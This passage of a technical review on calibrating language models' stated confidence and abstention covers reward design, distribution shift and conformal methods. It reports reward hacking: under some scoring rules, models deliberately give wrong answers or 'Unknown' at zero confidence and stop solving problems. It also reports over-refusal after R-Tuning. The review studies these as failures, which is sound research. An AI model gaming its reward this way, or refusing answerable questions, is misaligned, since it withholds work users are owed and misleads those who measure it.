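| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR has the best calibration in both settings and loses less than a point of accuracy on HotpotQA. Its ECE on the new datasets is still 0.21, seven times its ECE on HotpotQA, although its AUROC hardly drops. The model can still rank its answers to unfamiliar questions by how likely they are to be correct, but its stated confidences are too inaccurate to be taken literally. When it gives contradictory answers to the same question on these datasets, their confidences also tend to add up to more than 100%.

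Averages over datasets hide some calibration results that are good only by luck. The model trained only for correctness states a confidence of 85% to 100% on every dataset. It appears well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because all the methods got about 90% of those questions right.

The model trained with the abstention reward never learned to state a confidence, and for this test the researchers told it never to abstain. Its ECE of 0.31 shows that training on one threshold doesn't produce graded confidence, but it doesn't measure how well the model abstains, which is what the reward was for. Damani and colleagues also suspect that such a reward limits learning, because a model that abstains on hard questions stops practicing them.

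RLCR changes the reward and also has the model analyze its own uncertainty in its response. The reward matters more for calibration. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

#### Results on mathematics and with other models

RLCR's advantage over the separate classifier is smaller when the training questions are math problems. On three math datasets, both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier separated right from wrong answers much better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). On five datasets from other fields, RLCR was slightly better calibrated than the better of two classifiers (ECE 0.25 against 0.27).

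Damani and colleagues closed the gap on math by adding a short supervised stage before RLCR. They fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, each with an analysis by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 but no confidence score, and AUROC rose to 0.78. But accuracy in other fields fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

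RLCR also improved calibration in two other models trained on HotpotQA. Compared with training for correctness alone, it lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

### When a deliberate mistake pays

The penalty for miscalibration has to be small enough compared with the reward for being right. Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for what happens otherwise, when a model gives answers it expects to be wrong so that it can report low confidence and avoid the penalty. Two modified rewards make this possible. Brier-2 doubles RLCR's penalty, and Log-1 replaces it with the logarithmic score (cross-entropy). Here is what an honest model earns on average:

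| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under Log-1, attempting a question with a 50% chance of success and stating that confidence honestly loses 0.19 on average, while answering nonsense with 0% confidence loses nothing. An attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 65%, or above 50% under Brier-2. Under Log-1, a model whose chance of success rises from 10% to 20% also earns less than before. A bigger reward for correctness would shrink this problem but not remove it, because the logarithmic score has no maximum penalty. For the Brier score, a correctness reward of 1 is just big enough to remove it.

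Damani and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an artificial task. The model sees between zero and five random draws from a hidden probability distribution over five options and has to predict the next draw, which it often can't do with much confidence. The prompt also allows it to give "−1", an answer that is always wrong, with a confidence of 0. After training with RLCR's reward, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly with an ECE of 0.02. After training with the logarithmic version, it answered "−1" on nearly every task. Its accuracy was 0, and its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00.

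The HotpotQA results showed no such collapse with the logarithmic reward. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and calibration was slightly worse. But all the test questions came with the paragraphs needed to answer them, so this test could have missed a model that had stopped trying only on the hardest training questions.

To look for this selective behavior, Tan and colleagues split the test questions by difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA from which they removed two sources at random. A question is harder if the missing sources were relevant. The table gives accuracy in percent.

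| Reward | Altered HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | Original HotpotQA | DeepMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 | 53.1 |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 |

The pattern fits the theory well. Brier-2 reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Log-1, which has the higher break-even point, reduced them more at every difficulty level. On the original HotpotQA, where the model is right about 65% of the time, neither reward did much harm, so testing only on those questions would not have revealed the problem.

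Some of these deliberate mistakes are effectively abstentions. Tan and colleagues found that a model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under Brier-2, that response earns 0, while an honest answer earns a positive reward on average only if its chance of being right is above 50%, so the reward implicitly sets a 50% threshold for answering. This may be acceptable to someone who wants a model that abstains below 50%.

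The DeepMath results are a reason not to train models to abstain this way. The model could learn to solve more than half of the easy problems, but under Brier-2 it stopped solving any. Overconfidence early in training may explain this. At 100% confidence, Brier-2 gives 1 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, so answering scores higher on average than "Unknown" only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time. A model that starts overconfident could therefore stop answering before it learns either to solve the problems or to lower its confidence.

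### From one threshold to all of them

Tan and colleagues show that the Brier-based reward can be built from three-valued rewards. They start with the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) at threshold t. Each value of t defines a separate game in which the model either answers or abstains.

Now let the model state a confidence s once, and let that number decide its move in every game. It answers in the games with t below s and abstains in the rest, where it earns nothing. If the game at threshold t has weight w(t), its total reward is

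- for a correct answer, the integral of w(t) from 0 to s;
- for a wrong answer, minus the integral of w(t) · t/(1 − t) from 0 to s.

The weight w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives RLCR's rewards. The first integral becomes 2s − s², so a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − s)². In the second integral, the factors of 1 − t cancel, leaving the integral of 2t, so a wrong answer earns −s².

The weight only compensates for the scale of the penalties. Multiplying a game's payoffs by 1 − t gives the version of the scoring rule that Terven and colleagues use. On that scale, every threshold has the same weight, and RLCR's reward is twice the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

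Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that honestly states 60% answers in every game with a threshold below 0.6, where answering gains points on average, and its average total is 0.36. If it states 90%, it also answers in games with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, where answering loses points on average, so its total falls to 0.27. If it states 30%, its total is also 0.27, because it misses the points it would gain on average from games with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6.

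A three-valued reward, which assigns one value each to correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, uses a single confidence threshold, t. At t = 0.5, the model only has to get its confidence on the right side of 50%, so distinguishing 60% from 90% doesn't change its reward. A proper scoring rule puts weight on all thresholds, so every such distinction affects the reward. Both use equally coarse labels, since each answer is marked only right or wrong.

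Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every reward that encourages both honest confidence and best effort is a weighted collection of these games, possibly with a fixed bonus for being right.

#### Leaning toward over- or underconfidence

The weights determine which kind of miscalibration is penalized more. If low thresholds have most of the weight, a model loses little by overstating its confidence, because the extra games it enters have higher thresholds, which carry little weight. The model loses less by understating its confidence when high thresholds have most of the weight.

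Tan and colleagues built a series of rewards on this principle. On a scale where RLCR weights all thresholds equally, their "Overconfidence-1000" reward gives a threshold near 0 about a thousand times the weight of one near 1. This makes it close to the plain correctness reward, which uses only the threshold t = 0. "Underconfidence-4" gives thresholds near 1 five times the weight of those near 0. The last reward in the series is a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, whose penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. For a wrong answer at 99% confidence, the penalty is 3.6 under the hybrid and 0.98 under RLCR.

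They trained three small models on up to four datasets each. Models trained only for correctness were the most overconfident, and overconfidence decreased as the weight moved toward high thresholds. The one exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often failed to follow the response format. In theory, reporting confidence honestly is the best policy under every reward in the series except plain correctness. The models were still overconfident or underconfident depending on the weights, which suggests that training stopped short of the best policy. This gives developers some control over which way a model errs.

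Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under these rewards as largely similar to accuracy after training for correctness alone. The hybrid reward is an exception on DeepMath, where accuracy fell from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy problems and from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard ones. The hybrid satisfies all their conditions, so an incentive to answer well is evidently not enough to preserve accuracy if confident mistakes are penalized very heavily while the model is still learning.

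### When all the responses are alike

Even a well-designed reward can't reinforce behavior that the model never tries. GRPO and similar algorithms learn from differences between responses to the same question, so they learn nothing from a question when its responses are all alike.

#### The vanishing cost of error

When the model answers in every response in a group instead of abstaining, the penalty for mistakes cancels out. Terven and colleagues write their reward as c − τa, where c is 1 for a correct answer and a is 1 for any answer, right or wrong. In such a group a is always 1, so every reward contains the same −τ, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

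For example, suppose the model gives two correct answers and six wrong ones. At τ = 0.85, each correct answer earns 0.15 and each wrong one earns −0.85, so the mean is −0.60. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The plain correctness reward has a mean of 0.25 and gives the same values after subtraction, so training for a cautious user is identical to training for one who doesn't mind mistakes. If all eight answers are wrong, every answer ends up at zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though it should clearly abstain.

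A single "I don't know" changes this. With one abstention and seven wrong answers at τ = 0.85, the abstention ends up at +0.74 and the wrong answers at −0.11. The model therefore has to abstain sometimes before training can teach it when to do so. A prompt that permits "I don't know", or some supervised training on refusals, can get it to start abstaining. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with this reward and prompts that allowed abstention, but their comparisons of different training setups were inconclusive.

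#### The narrow range of stated confidence

Stated confidence has the same problem. If all eight responses state 95%, their rewards differ only by whether the answer was right, so comparing them doesn't favor a lower number.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that models start out close to this situation. They sampled ten responses per math question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence was high on wrong answers too.

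They also prove that the push toward any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. If the model states value i with probability πᵢ, that value earns uᵢ on average and the model's overall average is J, then the gradient for the value is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Suppose the model is right on 40% of some set of questions but states "95%" 99 times in 100 and "40%" once. For the Brier part of the reward, the gradient toward "40%" is 0.003. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be 0.076, about 25 times as large. Training can still correct the model's stated confidence, since each update makes "40%" a little more common, but it may not do so before the training run ends.

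When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model had moved from one narrow range of confidence values to another that better matched its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder math benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. This narrow range may also explain why Damani and colleagues got their weakest result on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B. Their main model, which had only been trained on text prediction beforehand, ended up using the whole range of confidence.

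Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question, mark them right or wrong, and calculate the share q that are right.
2. Give each response a confidence target halfway between q and its own outcome (1 or 0).
3. Select the same number of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
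4. Replace the confidence in each response with its target and fine-tune the model. It learns to state confidence from all the responses, but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.
5. Continue with RLCR or a similar method.

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, q is 0.6, so the correct responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6 (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones therefore does best to state 60% for all of them, while a model that can is rewarded for stating higher confidence in the right ones. The clusters of three in APRICOT had a similar effect by accident.

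Wang and colleagues report that starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT reduced calibration error and improved the separation of right from wrong answers, with comparable accuracy, across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods. CalibSFT requires 50 graded responses per question before reinforcement learning begins.

### Announcing the payoffs in a prompt

A developer can also tell a model in the prompt how its answers will be scored. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM* without any training. They offered the model 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked for its confidence and gave it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. By the formula for three-valued rewards, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 0.7 to maximize its expected score.

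Zong and colleagues had the model give its best guess after each abstention, so they could tell whether abstaining had prevented a mistake. They measured how well it abstained by adding the share of its wrong answers that it withheld to the share of its correct answers that it gave, then subtracting 1. Abstaining at random scores 0, and abstaining on all the wrong answers and no others scores 1.

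The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The confidence cutoff ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and keeps the highest-ranked ones, as many as the I-CALM prompt kept. The last column is the average payoff per question under the announced rule, calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Quality of abstention | Average payoff |
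|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Confidence cutoff | 56% | 32.3% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The prompt made GPT-5 mini far more selective, but the model didn't follow the stated threshold. Its answers were right 64.5% of the time, below the 70% needed for answering to score better than abstaining. It would have scored higher, 0.40 per question, by always abstaining. Ranking the answers by stated confidence also worked slightly better, although I-CALM's confidence was better calibrated.

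GPT-5 mini is the least favorable case for I-CALM. Averaged over three models, the method's abstention quality was 28.7% higher than that of the strongest baseline with the same coverage. I-CALM was also more reliable than just allowing the model to say "I don't know", which made Llama-3-8B abstain on 99.8% of questions.

When Zong and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt, the announced payoff for abstaining had the largest effect on selective answering, and asking models to state their confidence kept them from abstaining indiscriminately. Prompting is therefore an easy way to make a model more cautious, and it works on commercial models that users can't train. But the payoff in the prompt doesn't reliably set the confidence level above which a model answers, so a developer has to measure how a given model behaves at each payoff.

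## Why does calibration fail when the questions change?

A confidence label is calibrated only for the mix of questions it was trained on. In the earlier example, "sure" covered two equally common types of question with accuracies of 95% and 65%, so it meant 80%. If only one in ten of the "sure" questions on a new test is of the easier type, the model gets 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68% of them right. The label is then 12 points too high, even though the model's accuracy on each type hasn't changed. If the model had stated 95% for the easier type and 65% for the harder one, both numbers would still be correct.

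### Errors that stop cancelling out

Let a and b be the model's accuracy on the two types. If the easier type's share of the "sure" questions changes from w to w′, the label becomes too high by

(w − w′)(a − b).

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.30, or 0.12. A label therefore stays calibrated under any change that doesn't alter the mix of questions within it. If the new test has half as many "sure" questions but the two types are still equally common among them, "sure" still means 80%.

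In training, the label's entire error of 0.0225 was grouping loss. On the new test, its average squared distance from each type's accuracy is still 0.0225, but 0.0144 (0.12²) of that is now calibration error and only 0.0081 is grouping loss. ECE on the training mix would have been zero, so measuring it there could not have predicted this change.

A user with an answering threshold τ of 0.75 gains 0.05 on average from each "sure" answer under the training mix and loses 0.07 under the new mix. With separate confidences, the same user would accept only the answers given 95% confidence and gain 0.20 from each under either mix.

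Graded confidence has the same problem if one number covers subjects with different accuracy. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) describes a model with an ECE of 0.02 on five subjects combined but a higher ECE on each subject separately, because overconfidence in some subjects cancelled out underconfidence in others. LLaMA-65B's ECE was also lower on MMLU as a whole than on most of its 57 subjects. Part of this difference is probably noise, since bins with few answers show gaps by chance, but the same pattern appeared with larger samples from XNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A low combined ECE therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration for someone who asks only about virology.

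### What has to stay the same

Separate confidences survived the new mix because the model's accuracy on each type stayed the same. Let z stand for everything the model can detect about a question and its answer. Confidence that was correct for each z in training is still correct on new questions if

Pr(correct | z) is the same in both sets, for every z in the new one.

Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. *To Adapt or to Annotate* (2022) defines it for question answering as a change in the distribution of questions and passages, while the distribution of answers for a given input stays the same. For calibration to hold, training must also have covered the kinds of questions the model now faces. For example, a model trained only on arithmetic has had no chance to learn how often it is right about law.

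Content shift can break the condition, because a cue that marked hard questions in training may mean something else in a new subject. Suppose a model trained on trivia correctly answers 90% of questions about famous subjects and 30% of questions about obscure ones. On a new test about popular misconceptions, it repeats many of them, so its accuracy falls to 40% on famous subjects and stays at 30% on obscure ones. The table compares using one average label for all questions with using a separate confidence for each type, assuming the two types are equally common in both training and the test.

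| Stated confidence (famous, obscure) | Brier score, trivia | Brier score, misconceptions | ECE, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 90%, 30% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Finer-grained confidence estimates are vulnerable to this kind of change. Here they do worse than the single average because they rely on a distinction that now barely matters.

A change of wording may be enough to weaken the cues. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested linear probes trained on textbook-style medical questions to predict whether a model's answer is right. Their AUROC was 0.095 lower on average when the questions were written in three other styles, with the largest drop on note-style text. AUROC can also fall because the new questions are more alike in difficulty, so a drop alone doesn't prove that the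 cues have changed meaning.

### Which way the error goes

Confidence usually follows a change in difficulty only part of the way. A coarse label stays the same for every question it covers, and graded confidence adjusts only as far as the model recognizes which questions are harder. If average confidence makes up a fraction k of the change in accuracy, then for a model that was calibrated in training,

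average confidence − accuracy = (1 − k)(training accuracy − new accuracy).

Suppose training accuracy was 60% and k is 0.5, so the model's average stated confidence moves half as far as its accuracy. On harder questions, where it gets 40% right, it states 50% on average and is overconfident by 10 points. On easier questions, where it gets 80% right, it states 70% on average and is underconfident by 10 points. This is why GPT-3, which was trained on arithmetic it mostly got wrong, was underconfident on questions with several correct answers, which were easier.

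An underconfident model that can abstain refuses too many questions. Suppose a model would get 70% of one type of question right and 20% of another, and training, in which both types were equally common, taught it to treat them alike. Its average accuracy is 45%, so at τ = 0.5 it learns to refuse both. If 90% of the new questions are of the easier type, it would get 65% of them right overall, but it still refuses them all.

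An older experiment shows the opposite error on harder questions. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained the language model BERT to find answers in passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and tested it on five other datasets. It got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and between 18% and 48% on the others. BERT gave its answers lower probabilities on the new datasets, but not low enough. Answers with a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets.

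BERT was underconfident on SQuAD because of how its answers were graded. SQuAD lists one correct answer per question for training but accepts several in testing. When testing accepted only one, BERT was well calibrated on SQuAD, though still overconfident elsewhere. Grading can also exaggerate overconfidence, because a stricter answer key lowers Pr(correct | z) even if the model answers just as well. Of 100 confident "mistakes" examined on TriviaQA, 62% were valid alternative answers or started or ended in a slightly different place from the reference answer.

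Whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident is harder to predict when the questions change in content as well as difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues' model, trained on trivia, was mostly underconfident on school math problems, even though it got most of them wrong.

### Why a correction for one dataset can mislead on another

Developers often correct confidence after training by fitting a simple function to questions with known answers. For P(True), let ℓ be the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Temperature scaling replaces ℓ with ℓ/T, and logistic scaling (also called Platt scaling) gives the confidence

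p = σ(αℓ + β),

where the developer chooses α and β to fit the outcomes. As long as T and α are positive, neither correction changes the ranking of the answers. A correction can therefore fit one dataset, mislead on another and leave AUROC exactly the same on both.

The offset β partly reflects the model's accuracy on the dataset used for fitting. Suppose accuracy was 60% on that dataset and is 30% on new questions, but the distributions of scores for right and wrong answers are each unchanged. A smaller share of the answers at any given score is now right. The odds of being right are the old odds times (0.3/0.7) / (0.6/0.4), or 0.29, so answers that the correction gives a 70% chance of being right are right only 40% of the time. The scores separate right from wrong answers as well as before, but the offset still reflects the old accuracy.

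Terven and colleagues fitted logistic scaling to Qwen3-14B's answers to 500 TriviaQA questions and used it unchanged on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. They released only answers with corrected confidence above 0.65, so at most 35% of the released answers should have been wrong. The actual error rate was 23.0% on new TriviaQA questions and 63.2% (67 of 106 answers) on NQ-Open.

The correction still improved the Brier score on NQ-Open, from 0.544 to 0.237, because the raw scores were even more overconfident. But 0.237 is barely better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. The scores also separated correct answers from wrong ones less well on NQ-Open (AUROC 0.648) than on TriviaQA (0.779), so the offset wasn't the only problem. Strict grading accounts for some of the errors too. An annotator who reviewed 75 of the NQ-Open responses found 19 correct answers that exact matching had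 marked wrong.

Correcting a model's confidence can make calibration worse on new kinds of questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one version of its method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities on a different math dataset. The paper suggests that the relation between token probability and agreement among answers varies across datasets.

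### When the model changes

Fine-tuning a model can change its calibration even if the questions stay the same, because it changes both which of its answers are right and how confident it is in them. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured 12 confidence scores before and after fine-tuning, for six models on translation, questions about passages, and school math. Calibration worsened in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and improved in the other 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the cases that worsened and 47 of those that improved.

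In this study, "calibration" means how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, not how closely confidence matches accuracy. That makes the result more serious in one way, because rescaling the confidence can't fix a bad ranking.

The nearly even split may be partly an artifact. For all 18 pairs of model and task, the reported changes for average token probability and average token entropy are close in size but opposite in sign. For example, the changes for BART on translation are +0.209 and −0.208. High entropy usually goes with low probability, so the two scores should improve or worsen together. They would move in opposite directions if the study had treated high entropy as high confidence.

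The comparison also starts from models that hadn't yet learned the tasks. Between the first and last pass through the training data, calibration worsened in 110 of the 216 cases, but only two of these changes were significant. The paper did find that further training raised the average token probability of most outputs whether or not their quality improved, which is a plausible cause of miscalibration.

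A developer who changes the model can refit the correction with a modest number of labeled answers. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates the confidence of models whose internals are hidden, fitted logistic scaling to about 100 labeled examples from each new model. This cut ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 and left the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged.

### Learning from several datasets

Training on several datasets makes a model rely less on cues that predict correctness in only one of them. If questions about famous subjects are easy in one dataset and hard in another, a model trained on both is less likely to associate fame with being right. It may also learn to recognize the type of dataset and adjust its confidence accordingly.

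Kamath and colleagues tested this approach with a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. The calibrator used the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with BERT's five highest probabilities. One version learned from 4,000 SQuAD examples, and another from 2,000 SQuAD examples and 2,000 from a second dataset. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a third dataset that was new to both BERT and the calibrator. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while getting 80% of its answers right, averaged over 20 pairs of datasets.

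| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% |

Most of the gain came from having a calibrator at all, and the second dataset added only 2.4 points. The second dataset helped most when it resembled the test data. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped each other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because its questions require multiple steps.

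The calibrator had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source. If BERT is overconfident on every question from a new dataset, it may still rank those questions well relative to each other. But when they are mixed with SQuAD questions, the overconfidence harms the ranking, because wrong answers to the new questions then rank above right answers to the SQuAD questions.

Labeled examples from the new setting are more useful, but a few may not be enough. Li, Khandelwal and Guu compared several corrections on mixtures of subjects. The table gives the average ECE.

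| Correction | PaLM2-Large, XNLI | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| One temperature for all mixtures | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Temperature from 20 labeled examples of each mixture | 0.094 | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Recalibrator given 20 unlabeled examples of each mixture | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.074 |

A single temperature barely helped, as one would expect if some subjects need higher confidence and others lower. Fitting a temperature to 20 labeled examples made calibration worse. Accuracy measured on 20 answers has a standard error of up to 11 points, which is larger than the calibration error the correction was supposed to remove. In *Pinocchio*, the standard error with 100 examples was at most 5 points and the initial ECE was 27, so there was much more calibration error to remove.

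The recalibrator in the last row addresses the mixture problem directly. It is a second language model that the researchers trained on 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history. It uses 20 questions without answers to infer what kind of mixture they come from and predict how accurate the first model will be at each level of confidence. It also did better than a single shared correction on kinds of text missing from its training data. But it can't detect from unlabeled questions that a familiar-looking cue has changed its meaning, so, like separate confidences, it needs those cues to keep their meaning.

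### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods choose a threshold for abstaining that comes with a mathematical guarantee, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied one to Gemini Pro:

1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers.
2. Have the model answer each question, then sample ten more answers. The score is the number of samples that match the first answer, as judged by the model itself.
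3. Find the lowest score threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of calibration questions that the model answers wrongly when it abstains below the threshold, and α is the highest acceptable error rate.
4. Abstain on any new question whose score is below the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the threshold can let through at most nine wrong answers. The chance that the model answers a new question wrongly is then at most 10%, averaged over possible draws of the calibration questions. This guarantee holds even if the scores are uninformative, but the model may then have to abstain on most questions.

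This error rate is a share of all questions, including those the model abstains on. A model that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong satisfies α = 10%, although half its answers are wrong.

The guarantee requires that the calibration questions and the new question be exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have appeared in is equally likely. Random draws from the same pool meet this requirement. The new question is then no more likely to get a wrong answer than any of the calibration questions, so their error rate is informative about it. When the mix of questions changes, the requirement is no longer met, and the calibration error rate may not hold for the new questions. Suppose a model answers half of the calibration questions and is right on 80% of those, so that 10% of all questions get a wrong answer. If the model still answers half of the new questions but its accuracy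 on those falls to 68%, as in the mixture at the start of this section, 16% of all the new questions get a wrong answer.

Experiments have found that conformal thresholds can fail when the calibration data differs from the test questions. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) uses a threshold to decide how much of a model's written reasoning to accept, aiming for at most a 5% risk that the accepted part contains an error. When the threshold came from arithmetic problems, the risk on GSM8K was 14.8%. A threshold from GSM8K kept the risk on arithmetic problems close to the target, but only by luck, since the guarantee didn't apply in either direction. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found frequent failures on three datasets when the calibration data came from a different source. Some scoring methods seemed robust with one model but failed with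 another.

The guarantee can also fail when a developer changes the settings used to run the model. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied conformal sets, which list several candidate answers and should include the correct one 90% of the time. They kept the questions and trained models the same but varied the sampling temperature and the quantization (how coarsely the computer stores the model's parameters). For eight small models on MMLU-Pro, the sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same settings as the test, and 63.9% on average when it used different ones.

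Doula and Mühlhäuser also describe a remedy, which is to calibrate separately under each setting and use the most conservative threshold. The guarantee then holds for each of those settings. A developer could do the same for abstention by calibrating on several datasets and adopting the strictest threshold. The model would abstain more often than necessary on the easier datasets, and the guarantee still wouldn't extend to questions unlike those in any of the calibration datasets.

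## Which training methods hold up on unfamiliar questions?

Few experiments train several abstention methods on the same questions and then compare them on other datasets. An and Xu ran one to test FISCORE, their reinforcement-learning method. It rewards the model for writing "sure" after an answer if at least five of its ten samples have the same meaning as that answer, and "unsure" otherwise.

They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 ParaRel questions. They tested the models on new ParaRel questions and on three datasets not used in training, which were TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For comparison, they trained the same models with R-Tuning (the version that replaces answers with refusals) and with the semantic-entropy labels of Tjandra and colleagues. They also tested two prompts without training.

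The table gives the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for known and unknown questions, which is the combined score An and colleagues used for GeoDe. Each cell lists the Llama3 score first and the Qwen2.5 score second.

| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: may say "I don't know" | 63.2 / 64.1 | 44.5 / 56.6 | 53.0 / 43.3 | 54.5 / 24.5 |
| Prompt: add "sure" or "unsure" | 69.3 / 80.2 | 55.0 / 59.9 | 25.9 / 39.9 | 28.0 / 49.2 |
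| R-Tuning | 79.0 / 82.7 | 49.5 / 54.4 | 43.5 / 38.7 | 39.5 / 48.3 |
| Entropy labels, supervised | 76.6 / 76.5 | 47.7 / 45.4 | 40.0 / 47.2 | 31.0 / 54.0 |
| Entropy labels, reinforcement learning | 73.9 / 79.0 | 65.0 / 72.0 | 49.5 / 55.3 | 57.0 / 61.0 |
| FISCORE | 74.3 / 76.6 | 70.8 / 81.1 | 61.3 / 66.8 | 62.3 / 64.6 |

R-Tuning is the best method on ParaRel with both models, and FISCORE is the best on every other dataset. On those other datasets, R-Tuning does worse than the better of the two prompts in all six cases, even though prompting involves no training.

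The main problem is over-refusal. Llama3 got 68.4% of the TriviaQA questions right before R-Tuning and only 26.3% after. Even if R-Tuning had prevented all of the original model's mistakes, it would be worthwhile only for users with an answering threshold τ above 0.57. After FISCORE instead, the model still got 61.7% right, and its F1 scores imply that it answered at most 19% of the questions wrongly, compared with 31.6% originally. FISCORE is therefore worthwhile for users with τ above about 0.35.

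Differences in question difficulty may explain some of the over-refusal. A model that learns to be cautious on hard questions tends to refuse too many easy ones, and TriviaQA was easier for Llama3 than ParaRel, where it got 48.8% of the questions right before training. But R-Tuning also cut accuracy on Natural Questions, which was harder than ParaRel, from 37.1% to 10.8%.

### How much of FISCORE's advantage comes from its labels?

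An and Xu's main claim is that judging each answer separately works better than giving the whole question one label. Two methods in their comparison help test this because both use the same coarse entropy labels, but only one uses reinforcement learning. For Llama3 on TriviaQA, the score with these labels rises from 47.7 with supervised training to 65.0 with reinforcement learning. FISCORE raises it further to 70.8.

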